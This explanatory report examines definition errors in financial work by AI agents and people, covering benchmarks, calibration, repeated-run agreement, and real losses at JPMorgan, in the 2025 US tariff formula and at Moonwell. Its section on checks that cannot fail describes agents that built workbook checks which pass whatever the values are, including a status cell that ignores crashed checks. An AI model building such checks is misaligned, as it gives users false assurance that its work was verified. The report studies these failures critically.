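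In one of the larger tasks, a ten-year daily model with 130 questions, seven agents confused a balance with a change. Asked how much cash had come in from issuing shares, they reported the total share capital on the balance sheet, 933.6 million, instead of the correct 26.4 million. Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly.

The same task requires the company's value on 20 July 2027. Excel's NPV function adds up the present values of future cash flows as of one period before the first cash flow. Here, that date is 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early. Poeltl and colleagues describe this as a mistake that is easy to make in this task, not one they saw an agent make.

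The size of the mistake depends on the discount rate and on the company's debt. Suppose NPV gives $100 million at a discount rate of 8%, and the company pays out no cash during the 201 days. The value on the requested date is

100 × 1.08^(201/365) = $104.3 million

The uncorrected value of the business is about 4% too low. If the company has net debt of $60 million, its shares are worth $44.3 million, but the uncorrected calculation gives $40 million, which is about 10% too low. That result would not look wrong by itself, since a slight change in the discount rate could easily have the same effect.

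### Checks that cannot fail

Nearly every agent in MBABench-2.0 added a sheet of checks to its workbook. These checks often confirm only that the workbook is internally consistent, so they can miss errors like the salary mistake. Before tax, an extra $6,000 of salary reduces both profit and cash by $6,000, so both sides of the balance sheet fall by the same amount. The balance check therefore passes even though salaries are double what they should be.

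Some checks pass no matter what the agent enters. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra forecast each value as the average of the past five years' figures, then checked that the forecast was between the lowest and highest of those figures. An average always falls within that range, so the check would pass even if all five figures measured the wrong thing.

Other workbooks had an overall status cell that missed broken checks. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, a model from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the cell counted the checks that displayed "FAIL" and showed "OK" if there were none. A check that crashed displayed an error code instead, so the formula did not count it. Poeltl and colleagues found status cells with this kind of fault in dozens of workbooks from several agents.

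A useful check needs a second method of reaching the answer. For example, multiplying the number of employees by their annual salary would expose a doubled payroll. In two of its four harnesses, Claude Fable 5.1 compared results such as profit margins and bond prices with explicit outside ranges more often than other models did, but it sometimes derived those ranges from the workbook's own inputs.

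Language models also do much of the grading. MBABench-2.0 marks final answers by fixed rules, so the accuracy figures above do not depend on a model's judgment. GPT-5.6 Sol judges 109 of the other criteria, such as whether row labels are clear. Experts checked 1,152 of its verdicts on 12 workbooks and agreed with 96.4%. The model missed 11.1% of the faults that the experts found and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that the workbooks met. It missed 3.4% of the faults that task authors had planted in otherwise correct workbooks.

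In the original MBABench, Yen and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and it was right on 92% of 408 expert-labelled verdicts. Both judges could compare the agent's work with a reference solution, which someone reviewing a new financial model does not have.

### A ratio copied from the next row

Existing workbooks create a different problem, because a nearby formula can lead an agent to use the wrong definition. In *SpreadsheetBench 2*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed some of the contents of finished business workbooks or added errors, then asked agents to complete or repair them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the eight models tested. On financial modelling tasks, it filled in an average of 89.7% of the required cells correctly but completed only 34% of the workbooks without an error.

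In one task, the agent had to complete a model of Procter & Gamble, including its debt-to-equity ratio. The next row already contained the ratio of debt to total capitalisation, whose formula adds short-term and long-term borrowings. The agent copied this sum into the new formula, but the reference solution divides only long-term borrowings by equity. In one cell, the agent's result was 0.4591 and the reference answer was 0.2265.

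The agent explained in detail how it calculated the company's cost of capital but gave no reasoning for this ratio. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it treated the formula as a simple copying task. A reviewer who reads only the parts an agent explains at length could miss this kind of error.

Their classification of failures has no category for definition errors. They list the ratio error under "wrong target selection", which covers agents that know what to do but apply it to the wrong cells. As with the financial questions, counting only formula errors would miss this mistake.

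An agent can also know a textbook formula and still apply it incorrectly. While completing a model of a bank, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote reasonable formulas, such as book value per share equals total equity divided by the number of shares, but their cell references did not match the workbook's layout. Only 3 of the 73 required cells were correct. The agent also filled cells that had to stay empty for other formulas to work, which caused further errors elsewhere.

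### One score for many kinds of work

Overall accuracy counts failures as different as these in the same score. The testing company Vals AI ranks models by overall accuracy on questions about public companies' filings. In its test, *Finance Agent v2*, agents can search filings and the web, look up share prices and use a calculator. On 29 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first of 81 models with 65.4%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 61.4% and Muse Spark Open with 61.3%. Vals AI has since replaced v2 with version 2.1.

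The overall score of 65.4% covers tasks of very different difficulty. The best model scored 84.8% on analysing earnings, but no model scored above 34.5% on financial modelling. The top score was 52.0% on comparisons of similar companies, where analysts must put each company's figures on the same basis. The overall score is therefore a poor guide for a company that wants an agent to build valuations.

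Each question has several weighted checks. An answer that misses a minor point gets partial credit, but one that fails an essential check gets zero. Vals AI also reports the share of answers that pass every check, and lists the best result as 50.88% in one place and 55.79% in another. By either figure, the best model fails at least one check in more than 40% of its answers.

Scores from different versions of Vals AI's *Finance Agent* test are not comparable. Claude Opus 4.7 led v1.1 in May 2026 with 64.4%, but it scored 51.5% on version 2, which has harder questions and stricter limits on numerical error. Comparing May's top score of 64.4% with October's top score of 65.4% on version 2 therefore understates how much agents improved.

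Rankings also change with the kind of work. Gemini 3.8 Flash came second in the Vals AI test but passed no tasks in MBABench-2.0. GPT-6 Astra came 34th in the Vals AI test but had the highest pass rate in MBABench-2.0 when it ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. Some of this difference comes from MBABench-2.0's presentation standards, which have no equivalent in a test of written answers.

Scores within one version help to put older results in context. On version 2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two of the three models behind the indicator agents of Yang and colleagues, scored 42.6% and 51.0%. Their successors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 61.4% and 58.1%, so current agents would probably fail fewer than 60% of the indicator questions. If they failed 40%, definition errors would make up 1.9% to 9.0% of all answers, based on the same labels. This assumes that the mix of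 errors hasn't changed, but it may have if newer agents have mainly become better at finding data.

An accuracy score also ignores how close a wrong answer is to the right one. OpenAI's small GPT 5.4 Nano needed 34 rounds of work to value a company, while Claude Opus 4.7 needed 12. Nano's numbers were close to the expected ones but failed most of the checks. A reader without the reference answer could have believed the valuation despite its near-zero score.

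Full marks may cover only part of an answer. One question in version 1.1 asked how the number of shares Netflix bought back had changed between the fourth quarters of 2023 and 2024. The sample answer correctly calculated a 79% fall, attributed it largely to a higher share price, and received full marks. But the monthly figures in the same answer show that Netflix also cut its spending on buybacks by 64%, from $2.50 billion to $0.91 billion. If spending had stayed the same, the higher price would have reduced the number of shares bought back by only 42%.

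### Faults in the answer key

The benchmark's reference answers may contain poor analysis. In that case, an agent can score well by repeating a doubtful choice or lose marks for a better answer.

A question in version 2 of the Vals AI test asks whether the health insurer Centene had to pay rebates to policyholders in 2020 or 2025. US insurers owe rebates if they spend less than a minimum share of premiums on medical care, either 80% or 85% depending on the type of plan. In 2020, Centene had medical costs of $86.3 billion and premium revenue of $100.1 billion, a ratio of 86.2%. An agent that used the wrong definition of revenue and divided by combined premium and service revenue of $103.8 billion would get 83.1%, which would put Centene below the 85% minimum instead of above it.

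The sample answer uses the correct revenue figure, concludes that Centene as a whole owed no rebate in either year, and passes every check. It also includes the caveat that the minimum-spending rule applies to individual plans rather than to the whole company. Centene recorded liabilities under that rule of $238 million at the end of 2020 and $294 million at the end of 2025, so "Yes, on some plans" seems a better answer. If one of the essential checks requires a "no", an agent that gave the better answer would score zero.

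A similar objection applies to the Procter & Gamble ratio. Zhu and colleagues say that debt-to-equity conventionally uses only long-term borrowings, but many analysts also include short-term borrowings. The task asked only for the ratio, and the neighbouring formula used total borrowings. Unless another part of the workbook settled the definition, the agent's mistake was failing to state its convention, not using the wrong quantity.

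Benchmark makers take steps against such problems. For *SpreadsheetBench 2*, two finance professionals independently solved each task, which someone else had written, and the team revised the task until their solutions agreed with the reference. The researchers started with about 400 tasks, dropped about 80 and repaired 96 of the 321 they kept, so reviewers caught faults in about 44% of the original tasks. For version 1.1 of its test, Vals AI had finance experts review the data and replaced many relative dates, such as "current year", with fixed ones.

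To remove ambiguity from the instructions, Poeltl and colleagues gave every agent a list of house rules, including how to count days and which sign to use for costs. Their grader also accepts a cost with the opposite sign, which avoids disputes like the one over GPT-5-mini's subtraction. Where finance has no uniform definition, they follow prevailing industry practice. Reviewers can agree on a practice that isn't the only reasonable one, so some of the 28% of failures attributed to poor professional judgment may be disagreements about conventions.

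Faulty reference answers can explain a larger share of the lost points when a system scores high. Tang and colleagues corrected 7.1% of the answers in the older datasets they checked. If the same share were wrong in the indicator benchmark, those errors would explain at most about 7 of the 60 percentage points that the best system lost. In the earnings category of the Vals AI test, the leading model lost 15.2 points, and the same error rate could explain almost half of them.

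## Experiments that withhold the definition or measure confidence

Someone labelling a failed answer can mistake a wrong definition for bad data. An experiment can avoid this by asking the same question twice and changing only whether the model receives the formula. Without the formula, leading models got 13 to 19 percentage points fewer single values right when working from company accounts. Researchers have also given many agents the same data and question to see which measures they choose, and have tested whether confidence or agreement between repeated runs separates right answers from wrong ones. Confidence and agreement both help a little but miss many errors.

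### The same question with and without the formula

*Are the Financial Reasoning from LLMs Credible?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FinIndices, a benchmark in which models calculate financial indicators from companies' full accounts. Its test set has 483 questions that require one value and 157 that require a table. Models are tested both with the formula in the prompt, taken from a textbook or accounting standard, and without it, when they have to supply it themselves.

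| Model | Single value, with formula | Single value, without | Table, with formula | Table, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.6% | 64.9% | 70.7% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.5% | 65.8% | 65.6% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.3% | 60.9% | 66.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.8% | 57.0% | 65.6% | 31.2% |

On single values, the loss of 12.7 to 18.8 points equals 37% to 44% of each model's failures without the formula. Unlike the test by Yang and colleagues, this one changes only the formula, not the data. The loss still includes both wrong formulas and definition errors, because a written formula helps a model avoid both.

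The larger drop on tables comes mostly from the scoring. A table gets full marks if every required value and the format are correct, and zero otherwise. The average table has 7.75 values over about two reporting periods, or roughly 3.8 indicators. If a wrong definition makes an indicator wrong in every period, and indicators fail independently, Gemini's table scores correspond to about 91% of indicators right with the formula (0.913^3.8 = 0.71) and 78% without it (0.777^3.8 = 0.38). That is a loss of about 14 points per indicator, close to the 15 points it lost on single values.

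### Balances, flows and running totals

Many of the questions combine a stock, which is an amount at one moment, with a flow, which builds up over a period. Suppose a company has revenue of $90 million in the first quarter, while the amount its customers owe rises from $40 million to $50 million. The FinIndices formulas use the average balance, $45 million, so revenue is twice the balance. A quarter counts as 90 days, so customers take 90/2, or 45 days, to pay. A model that uses the closing balance instead gets 50 days, and one that combines a single quarter's revenue with a 360-day year gets 180 days.

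Gemini completed 55 of the 86 tables that test this kind of matching (64%) when it had the formulas, but only 20 (23%) without them.

Running totals cause a different mistake. Interim reports in the benchmark give year-to-date figures, so a model has to subtract the first-quarter figure from the half-year figure to get the second-quarter figure. For the latest twelve months, it must add the current year-to-date figure to the last full-year figure, then subtract the figure for the same period of the previous year.

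Some questions leave out a report that the calculation needs. One asks how much a company's operating cash flow grew in the fourth quarter of 2023 but includes only the annual report, which shows 105.9 million yuan for 2023 and 4.6 million for 2022. The correct response is that the information is insufficient. A model that used the annual figures would report growth of about 2,197%, which is the correct rate for the full year but not an answer to the question about the fourth quarter.

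### Is the model wrong or just using another convention?

Models may have lost some marks by using a different convention from the benchmark's textbook. For example, if a company's annual revenue is eight times its average receivables, customers take 45.0 days to pay using a 360-day year and 45.6 days using a 365-day year. The scoring allows for differences in how a number is written, but not for a different day count. A model that used 365 days without being told which to use would lose the mark because of an unstated convention, not a definition error.

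Accounting labels can cause much larger differences. One question asks for a company's invested capital, which excludes liabilities that bear no interest. The reference solution treats notes payable as unpaid supplier bills, in line with Chinese practice, and gets 1,154 million yuan. In US accounts, the same label often means interest-bearing loans. Counting the notes as debt would raise the answer by 19%, to 1,369 million yuan. Even when given the formula, the model still has to decide which liabilities bear interest.

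The objection is weaker for running totals, because a full year's cash flow isn't a quarter's under any convention. The 13 to 19 points measure how often a model fails to reproduce the benchmark's definition unless it receives the formula. They aren't a rate of definition errors, because Tong and colleagues don't count disputed conventions separately from clear mistakes.

The answer key also has problems. In one worked example, the formula adds a company's selling, administrative and financial expenses over twelve months. The figures shown add up to 39.18 million yuan, but the reference answer is 36.06 million, which the solution attributes to unspecified "netting adjustments". A model that followed the formula would be marked wrong. Experts audited and corrected the test set, which may be why Gemini scored 70.7% on its tables but only 26.6% on those in a separate development set, with the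 formulas supplied in both cases. Faulty reference answers lower scores whether the formulas are supplied or withheld, so they don't by themselves create the gap between those two conditions.

### Shortcuts in a larger task

Tong and colleagues also argue that filling in a table makes models reason less carefully. When Gemini was asked only for the growth in a company's net assets, it correctly compared the balance with the one from a year earlier. When it had to fill in a table of four growth rates for another company, it used the balance at the start of the year, which was in the next column, and reported a fall of 3.25% instead of 4.22%. This is a definition error, since the growth formula was right.

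In another table, Gemini had to calculate operating net income as a share of total profit. It subtracted costs from revenue, left out write-downs, and got 129.82%. It had calculated the same indicator correctly for a different company when that was the only task.

These examples make the shortcut believable, but they don't show how common it is. The researchers chose them by hand, and each pair compares different companies' accounts. A stronger test would compare answers for the same indicator from the same accounts, requested once alone and once in a table.

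Training on worked solutions recovered part of the accuracy lost when the formula was withheld. Tong and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 6,301 solutions written by Gemini, and its accuracy on single values without the formula rose from 47.9% to 56.5%. Giving the model the formula instead of this training raised its accuracy to about 62%.

### Formulas in chains and in reverse

*FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems in which the answer from one formula becomes an input to the next. Language models wrote 424 questions based on 148 financial formulas, experts checked them, and a program linked them into chains. An answer counted as correct if it was within 0.1% of the reference. The table compares the accuracy of two models that wrote programs with the accuracy expected if each step failed independently. The expected accuracy is the one-formula score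 raised to the power of the number of formulas in the chain.

| Formulas | Questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Expected | GPT-4o | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 424 | 89.6% | – | 81.8% | – |
| 2 | 271 | 82.7% | 80.3% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| 3 | 194 | 79.4% | 71.9% | 41.2% | 54.7% |
| 4 | 57 | 54.4% | 64.5% | 19.3% | 44.8% |

Gemini's scores are roughly what independent mistakes would produce, and 57 questions are too few to conclude much from the shortfall in the last row. GPT-4o did clearly worse than expected, so combining the formulas caused errors it didn't make on the separate questions.

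He and colleagues examined 58 three-formula questions that GPT-4o failed after answering all three parts correctly on their own. They found 64 errors: 34 uses of the wrong formula or variant, 18 wrong numbers, nine confused units, and three programs that didn't run. The formula errors affected about 17.5% of the 194 three-formula questions, though some may be due to chance because the model's answers varied between runs. Definition errors could be counted under either wrong formulas or wrong numbers.

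Models were also less accurate when they had to use a formula in reverse. The simple interest formula usually gives the interest from the principal, rate and time, but a question can give the interest and ask for the rate. All 40 models did worse on these questions when they worked in text, and 32 did worse when they wrote programs. The gap was generally smaller for stronger models. He and colleagues suspect that the training data contain fewer reverse calculations, but did not test this.

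A third finding is that some models made unit errors that replaced correct but unusual inputs with more typical values. One question gave a fund's subscription fee as 0.1089, or 10.89%, which is possible but far above the usual range of up to 5%. Of the 34 models that used the fee, 11 changed it to 0.1089%. On a $100,000 subscription, a fee charged on the whole amount would fall from $10,890 to $109. In another question, 14 of 36 models changed a stock turnover rate of 141% to 1.41%. A check against normal ranges would accept the altered values and flag the correct ones.

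The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may handle longer chains much better. The two extreme values are also single examples, not a measured rate across the benchmark.

### Same data, different measures

All these questions have a reference answer, but many requests leave the choice of measure open. In *AI "Errors"*, Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026) repeated an experiment in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about trading in futures on a European share index. In 158 runs, they gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions and a description of the data. The 720 million trades were confidential, so the model wrote code without seeing them, and the researchers ran it on their own computers.

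One hypothesis was that market efficiency had not changed. In 112 runs (71%), the model measured efficiency with a variance ratio, which compares price swings over different intervals. In the other 46, it used autocorrelation, the correlation between successive price changes. To measure clients' share of trading volume, it counted volume in euros in 80 runs and in contracts in 78.

The next table shows the estimated yearly change in each quantity. The spread is the width, in percentage points, of the range containing the middle half of the estimates.

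| Quantity | Median, AI | Median, human | Spread, AI | Spread, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2% | −1.1% | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Realised trading spread | −0.2% | 0.0% | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| Clients' share of volume | −3.7% | −3.3% | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Clients' realised spread | −0.8% | 0.1% | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Client trades placed as market orders | 0.5% | 0.0% | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0% | 0.0% | 4.5 | 21.4 |

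The even split between euros and contracts barely affected the result. All contracts are worth about the same amount at any given time, so clients' share is nearly the same in either unit. The choice of unit does not need a warning by the standard of Yadav and colleagues.

A tenth of the AI estimates of annual growth in the share of client trades placed as market orders were above 120%. A share cannot grow that fast for long without passing 100%. When Huang and colleagues recalculated the estimates from the choices recorded for each run, their spread fell to zero. The extreme results therefore seem to come from how the model wrote or scaled the calculation, not from those choices.

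In a similar experiment, the choice of measure reversed the conclusion. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave ten years of trading data for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, to 150 agents running Anthropic's Claude Code and let them explore it themselves. The full question about volume was "Did daily trading volume change over time?", as given in their earlier paper, *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents* (2026).

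Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found growth of about 6.1% a year, while the other 60 counted shares and found a fall of about 4.6% a year. Both can be true, because if the number of shares traded falls by 4.6% and the price rises by 11%, dollar volume grows by about 6% (0.954 × 1.11 = 1.059). Neither group made a definition error, because the question did not specify the measure. But someone who received only one answer would have no reason to suspect that an equally defensible measure gives the opposite result.

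The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 percentage points across all 150 agents, but at most 0.25 points among agents that used the same measure. Stating the measure in the question would have removed nearly all the disagreement. But a definition doesn't always do this. The question on realised spreads included one, and estimates still spanned 5.3 points, partly because agents weighted trades differently.

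### What confidence reveals

A model's low stated confidence could warn users that its answer may be wrong. Such warnings are reliable if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models on a range of reasoning tasks, found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average.

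The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 200 general questions, was not the best calibrated. The benchmark uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Scores ranged from 0.103 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

Financial research systems can be far worse. On *ICBCBench* (2026), a test of longer financial research tasks, only six systems were both accurate and well calibrated. Several had calibration errors above 80%, which would happen if a system were 95% confident on average but right less than 15% of the time. A reviewer might still be able to use such a system's confidence to decide what to check first. For example, a system could be 99% confident when right and 90% confident when wrong, so that its probabilities were badly inflated but still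 separated right answers from wrong ones. The calibration errors therefore don't support the benchmark's conclusion that such confidence is essentially unrelated to correctness.

*Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) tested two models on FinQA, a set of questions about company filings. The stronger model was confident in 88.9% of its answers, and 75.0% of those were right. Of its other answers, 54.5% were right. Confidence therefore helped predict whether an answer was right, but about 22% of all answers were both confident and wrong. A reviewer who checked only the unconfident answers would miss about 81% of the model's errors.

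### Why repeated runs agree on the same mistake

Instead of asking the model for a probability, a user can run it several times and compare the answers. This catches errors that vary from run to run, but misses errors that recur because the model tends to misread a term the same way each time.

Suppose a question requires an average balance, but a model uses the closing balance in 70% of runs. A majority vote of five runs is then wrong 84% of the time, and a vote of 21 runs is wrong 97% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) describes the same effect for small models on hard science questions. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples reinforce it.

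*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) measured agreement among repeated answers to about 6,100 FinQA questions. Three small open models each gave one main answer and eight further samples per question. A main answer counted as unanimous if all eight samples matched it within 2%.

| Model | Accuracy | Unanimous answers that were wrong | Wrong answers that were unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 23% | 62% |
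| Gemma-2-9B | 68.1% | 19–20% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 15% | 13% |

The most accurate model also repeated its mistakes more often than any other. A reviewer who checked only the answers on which its runs disagreed would miss 62% of its errors. These errors are of all kinds, and Wang does not report how many involve a wrong definition.

Some of the unanimous errors may come from mistakes in the reference answers, because a model that answers correctly every time is marked wrong every time if the reference is wrong. If such mistakes were as common here as in the older datasets that Tang and colleagues corrected, they could explain up to about a third of Qwen's unanimous errors. The grading also misses some errors, because it accepts answers within 2% of the reference and answers that are off by a factor of 100 or 1,000.

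Wang turned off Qwen's reasoning mode, and reasoning may make repeated mistakes more common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. Stronger models show a similar pattern outside finance. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), leading models made few errors on a law school admission test, but when they got a question wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer in all five runs.

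A model's internal activity contains some information that its answers do not. Wang trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the activations inside each model. When a reviewer checked only the 20% of Qwen's answers that the probe ranked most likely to be wrong, they caught 45% of the errors. Checking the same number caught 37% when the model judged its own answers and 20% when the reviewer picked at random. The probe needs access to the model's internals, and it worked less well on a different set of financial questions. Ko and colleagues compared another approach, VerifiQuant, with agreement among five runs.

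Agents can also agree because they share a habit, even when more than one answer is valid. Gao and Xiao asked 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex their volume question, and 34 measured volume in shares. At that rate, five Codex agents would all choose shares about 87% of the time, and their user would probably never learn that dollar volume had risen.

Letting agents read each other's work did not solve this. After receiving written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of the Claude agents changed a measure, but their estimates were as spread out as before. After they read five top-rated reports, 87% of those using dollar volume switched to share volume, while 68% of those using share volume switched to dollar volume. Gao and Xiao found no analytical reason for the switches and attribute them to imitation.

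Using models from different companies exposes more of these choices. Based on the shares above, two Codex agents would use different volume measures about 6% of the time, while a Codex agent and a Claude agent would differ about 59% of the time. But different models can also default to the same method. All 158 GPT-5.2 runs on market efficiency and all 150 Claude agents estimated change over time by fitting a linear trend. Among the human teams, 36% did so for market efficiency, while 58% averaged the relative changes from one period to the next, an alternative that comparing the two models would not have revealed.

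## Case reports of money lost or misjudged through a misdefined quantity

The tests described so far put no real money at risk. Accounts of actual losses show what a misdefined quantity can cost and how people eventually notice it. The two best-documented cases are human mistakes, one in a bank's risk model and one in US trade policy. The AI cases from 2026 are smaller, their causes are less certain, and none clearly involves an agent that knew the right formula but entered the wrong quantity.

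### A sum instead of an average at JPMorgan

In 2012, JPMorgan lost $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank measured the danger of such positions by value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in 20. For this it needed the volatility of hazard rates, which express how likely a borrower is to default at a given time. The model started from the relative change in each rate:

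relative change = (new rate − old rate) / average of the two rates

Thorne and Collins report in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (2026), citing the bank's own inquiry, that the spreadsheet divided by the sum of the two rates instead of their average. The sum is twice the average, so every relative change came out at half its proper size. If a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the correct change is 0.2/2.1, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 0.2/4.2, or 4.8%. Halving every change also halves the standard deviation of the changes, the usual measure of volatility.

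The effect on VaR is less certain. *Breaking down an Excel error that led to a $6.2B loss* (Dear Analyst podcast, 2020) quotes the bank's task-force report, which places the error "in the calculation of the relative changes in hazard rates". The task force thought the error had probably halved the volatility, but could not determine how far it had lowered VaR. If the error affected only some instruments, it could even have raised the measured risk of offsetting bets. For example, two positions that always move by $10 million in opposite directions cancel out, but halving the measured movement of only one leaves an apparent risk of $5 million.

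The bank first reported a VaR of $67 million for the unit in the first quarter of 2012, then restated it as $129 million under its old method, according to GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR*. The whole gap can't be attributed to the division error, because the two figures come from different models and the task force found other faults in the new one.

The unit had a reason to welcome a lower VaR. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, it had exceeded its VaR limit for four days in a row in January, and the new model, introduced on 30 January, appeared to halve VaR immediately. The positions were therefore already too large for the limit before the faulty spreadsheet came into use, and nobody can say how much of the $6.2 billion loss the spreadsheet caused. Thorne and Collins also mention that the bank approved the model under pressure and that staff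 kept it running by copying and pasting data by hand.

According to the task force's report, the error was discovered after the bank had decided to abandon the model. A test with two simple numbers would have exposed it much earlier. A rise from 100 to 101 is a change of about 1% by any sensible definition, but the spreadsheet's method gives 0.5%. Checking units would not have helped, because the sum and the average of two rates have the same unit. Under the repair rule, this is a definition error, because replacing the sum with the average fixes the calculation.

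### Retail prices in the 2025 tariff formula

In April 2025, the Office of the US Trade Representative published a formula for the tariff that would balance US trade with each country. The tax news site RegFollower reproduces the definitions. m is US imports from the country, x is US exports to it, ε is the elasticity of import volumes with respect to import prices, and φ is the elasticity of import prices with respect to tariffs. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity for each 1% change in another.

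Raising the tariff by Δτ raises import prices by φΔτ, which changes imports by εφΔτm. Since ε is negative, imports fall. Trade balances when the remaining imports equal exports, so m + εφΔτm = x, which gives

Δτ = (x − m)/(εφm)

The office set ε at 4, omitting the minus sign its own definition required, and φ at 0.25. As Axios pointed out in *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025), these multiply to 1 and drop out. The tariff is then the trade deficit divided by imports.

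The value of φ did not fit its definition. The office defined φ as the elasticity of import prices but justified 0.25 with evidence on "tariff passthrough to retail prices", according to a copy of its explanation posted by the forum user Jordan117. Suppose an importer buys a lamp for $40 and a shop sells it for $100. A 20% tariff adds $8 to the importer's cost, a rise of 20%, so the import-price response is 1. If the shop raises its price to $105, the retail price rises by only 5%, a response of 0.25. The retail figure would have been suitable if the office had also measured demand against retail prices, but it used import prices.

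Economists Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, raised this objection in *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense*. They also rejected the idea behind the formula, but argued that even if one accepted it, the calculated rates were about four times too high. Axios' *Trump tariffs based on massive error, conservative think tank says* (2025) reported that, by their calculation, the formula should have given Vietnam a tariff of 12.2% instead of 46%. The ratio between those rates implies a φ of about 0.94.

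The size of the correction also depends on ε. The office cited evidence that the long-run response of imports is closer to 2, but chose 4 "to be conservative", since a larger response means a smaller tariff. The table shows the calculated tariff on a country that sells $100 billion of goods to the US and buys $40 billion from it.

| Inputs | ε | φ | Tariff that balances trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | −4 | 0.25 | 60% |
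| Import-price response corrected | −4 | 0.94 | 16% |
| Long-run demand response as well | −2 | 0.94 | 32% |

Changing both inputs roughly halves the published result instead of quartering it. The administration also announced only about half of each calculated rate, which offset part of the overstatement. Vietnam's announced rate of 46% was still nearly double the roughly 24% that the critics' version gives before any such halving.

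The defences on record do not address the choice of retail prices. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the formula on television on 3 April, three days before Axios reported the critics' objection. The White House did not immediately respond to the objection. LAist, a Los Angeles news site, partly defended the formula, saying it follows the basic logic that tariffs raise prices and reduce imports but is a very rough calculation that treats every product and country alike. Alberto Cavallo, the Harvard economist whose price research the office cited, said it was not clear that the office had used his findings properly.

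Later evidence supports the critics. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimate that 80% to 100% of the tariffs passed through to tariff-inclusive import prices, with 90% as their main estimate. Yotov and two World Bank co-authors (2026) recalculated the tariffs that would balance trade, using separate demand responses for different products and trading partners. For most countries, these tariffs were significantly smaller than those announced in April 2025.

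The cost of the mistake is hard to isolate because the government soon changed the rates. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists the first amending order on 8 April 2025, six days after the announcement. However, Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found that the tariffs actually applied in December 2025 still closely followed the 2024 trade deficits, as the formula would predict.

The critics could find this error because the office had published its definitions and the reason for each value. Without that explanation, 0.25 would have seemed plausible. Anyone who compared the definition with the explanation would have seen "import prices" in one and "retail prices" in the other.

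### A token priced at $1.12

Moonwell is a lending platform that runs on a blockchain. Borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as collateral, and if its value falls too low, anyone can repay some of their debt and take collateral in return. A program called an oracle supplies the prices. In February 2026, Moonwell's oracle had to price cbETH, a token that represents ether held by the exchange Coinbase and is worth slightly more than one ether. The calculation has two steps:

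dollar price of cbETH = price of cbETH in ether × price of ether in dollars

Rekt's *Moonwell* reports that new code in a lending program failed to multiply a token's price in ether by the dollar price of ether. The program therefore treated the price in ether, 1.12, as a price in dollars. The token's market price was around $2,200, so the program valued it at about one two-thousandth of its worth.

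Suppose a borrower has deposited ten tokens, worth $22,000, and owes $10,000. At the false price, the collateral is valued at $11.20. Ignoring fees and bonuses, a liquidator can repay $11.20 of the debt and take all ten tokens. The borrower loses the collateral, and the platform is left with almost $10,000 of unsecured debt. Across the platform, liquidators took 1,096 tokens, worth about $2.4 million at the market price, and Moonwell was left with $1.78 million in bad debt.

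Rekt says the episode lasted four minutes, by the end of which Moonwell's risk manager had cut the borrowing limit. The price was recognisably wrong even without understanding the formula. A rule that rejected any price far from the previous one would have blocked this one, and Rekt criticises Moonwell for having no such check. Labels that record a number's currency might also have prevented the error. The mistake is closer to a unit error than a definition error, because the code passed on the right token's value in the wrong currency.

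AI's role in the error is uncertain. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traces the error to a code change submitted by a Moonwell contributor and marked as co-authored by Claude Opus 4.6. That mark doesn't show who wrote the faulty line or chose the data feed. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the security auditor who first blamed the model later softened the criticism, saying that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, and faulted Moonwell's checks instead. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), names the model as co-author of the faulty code without this qualification.

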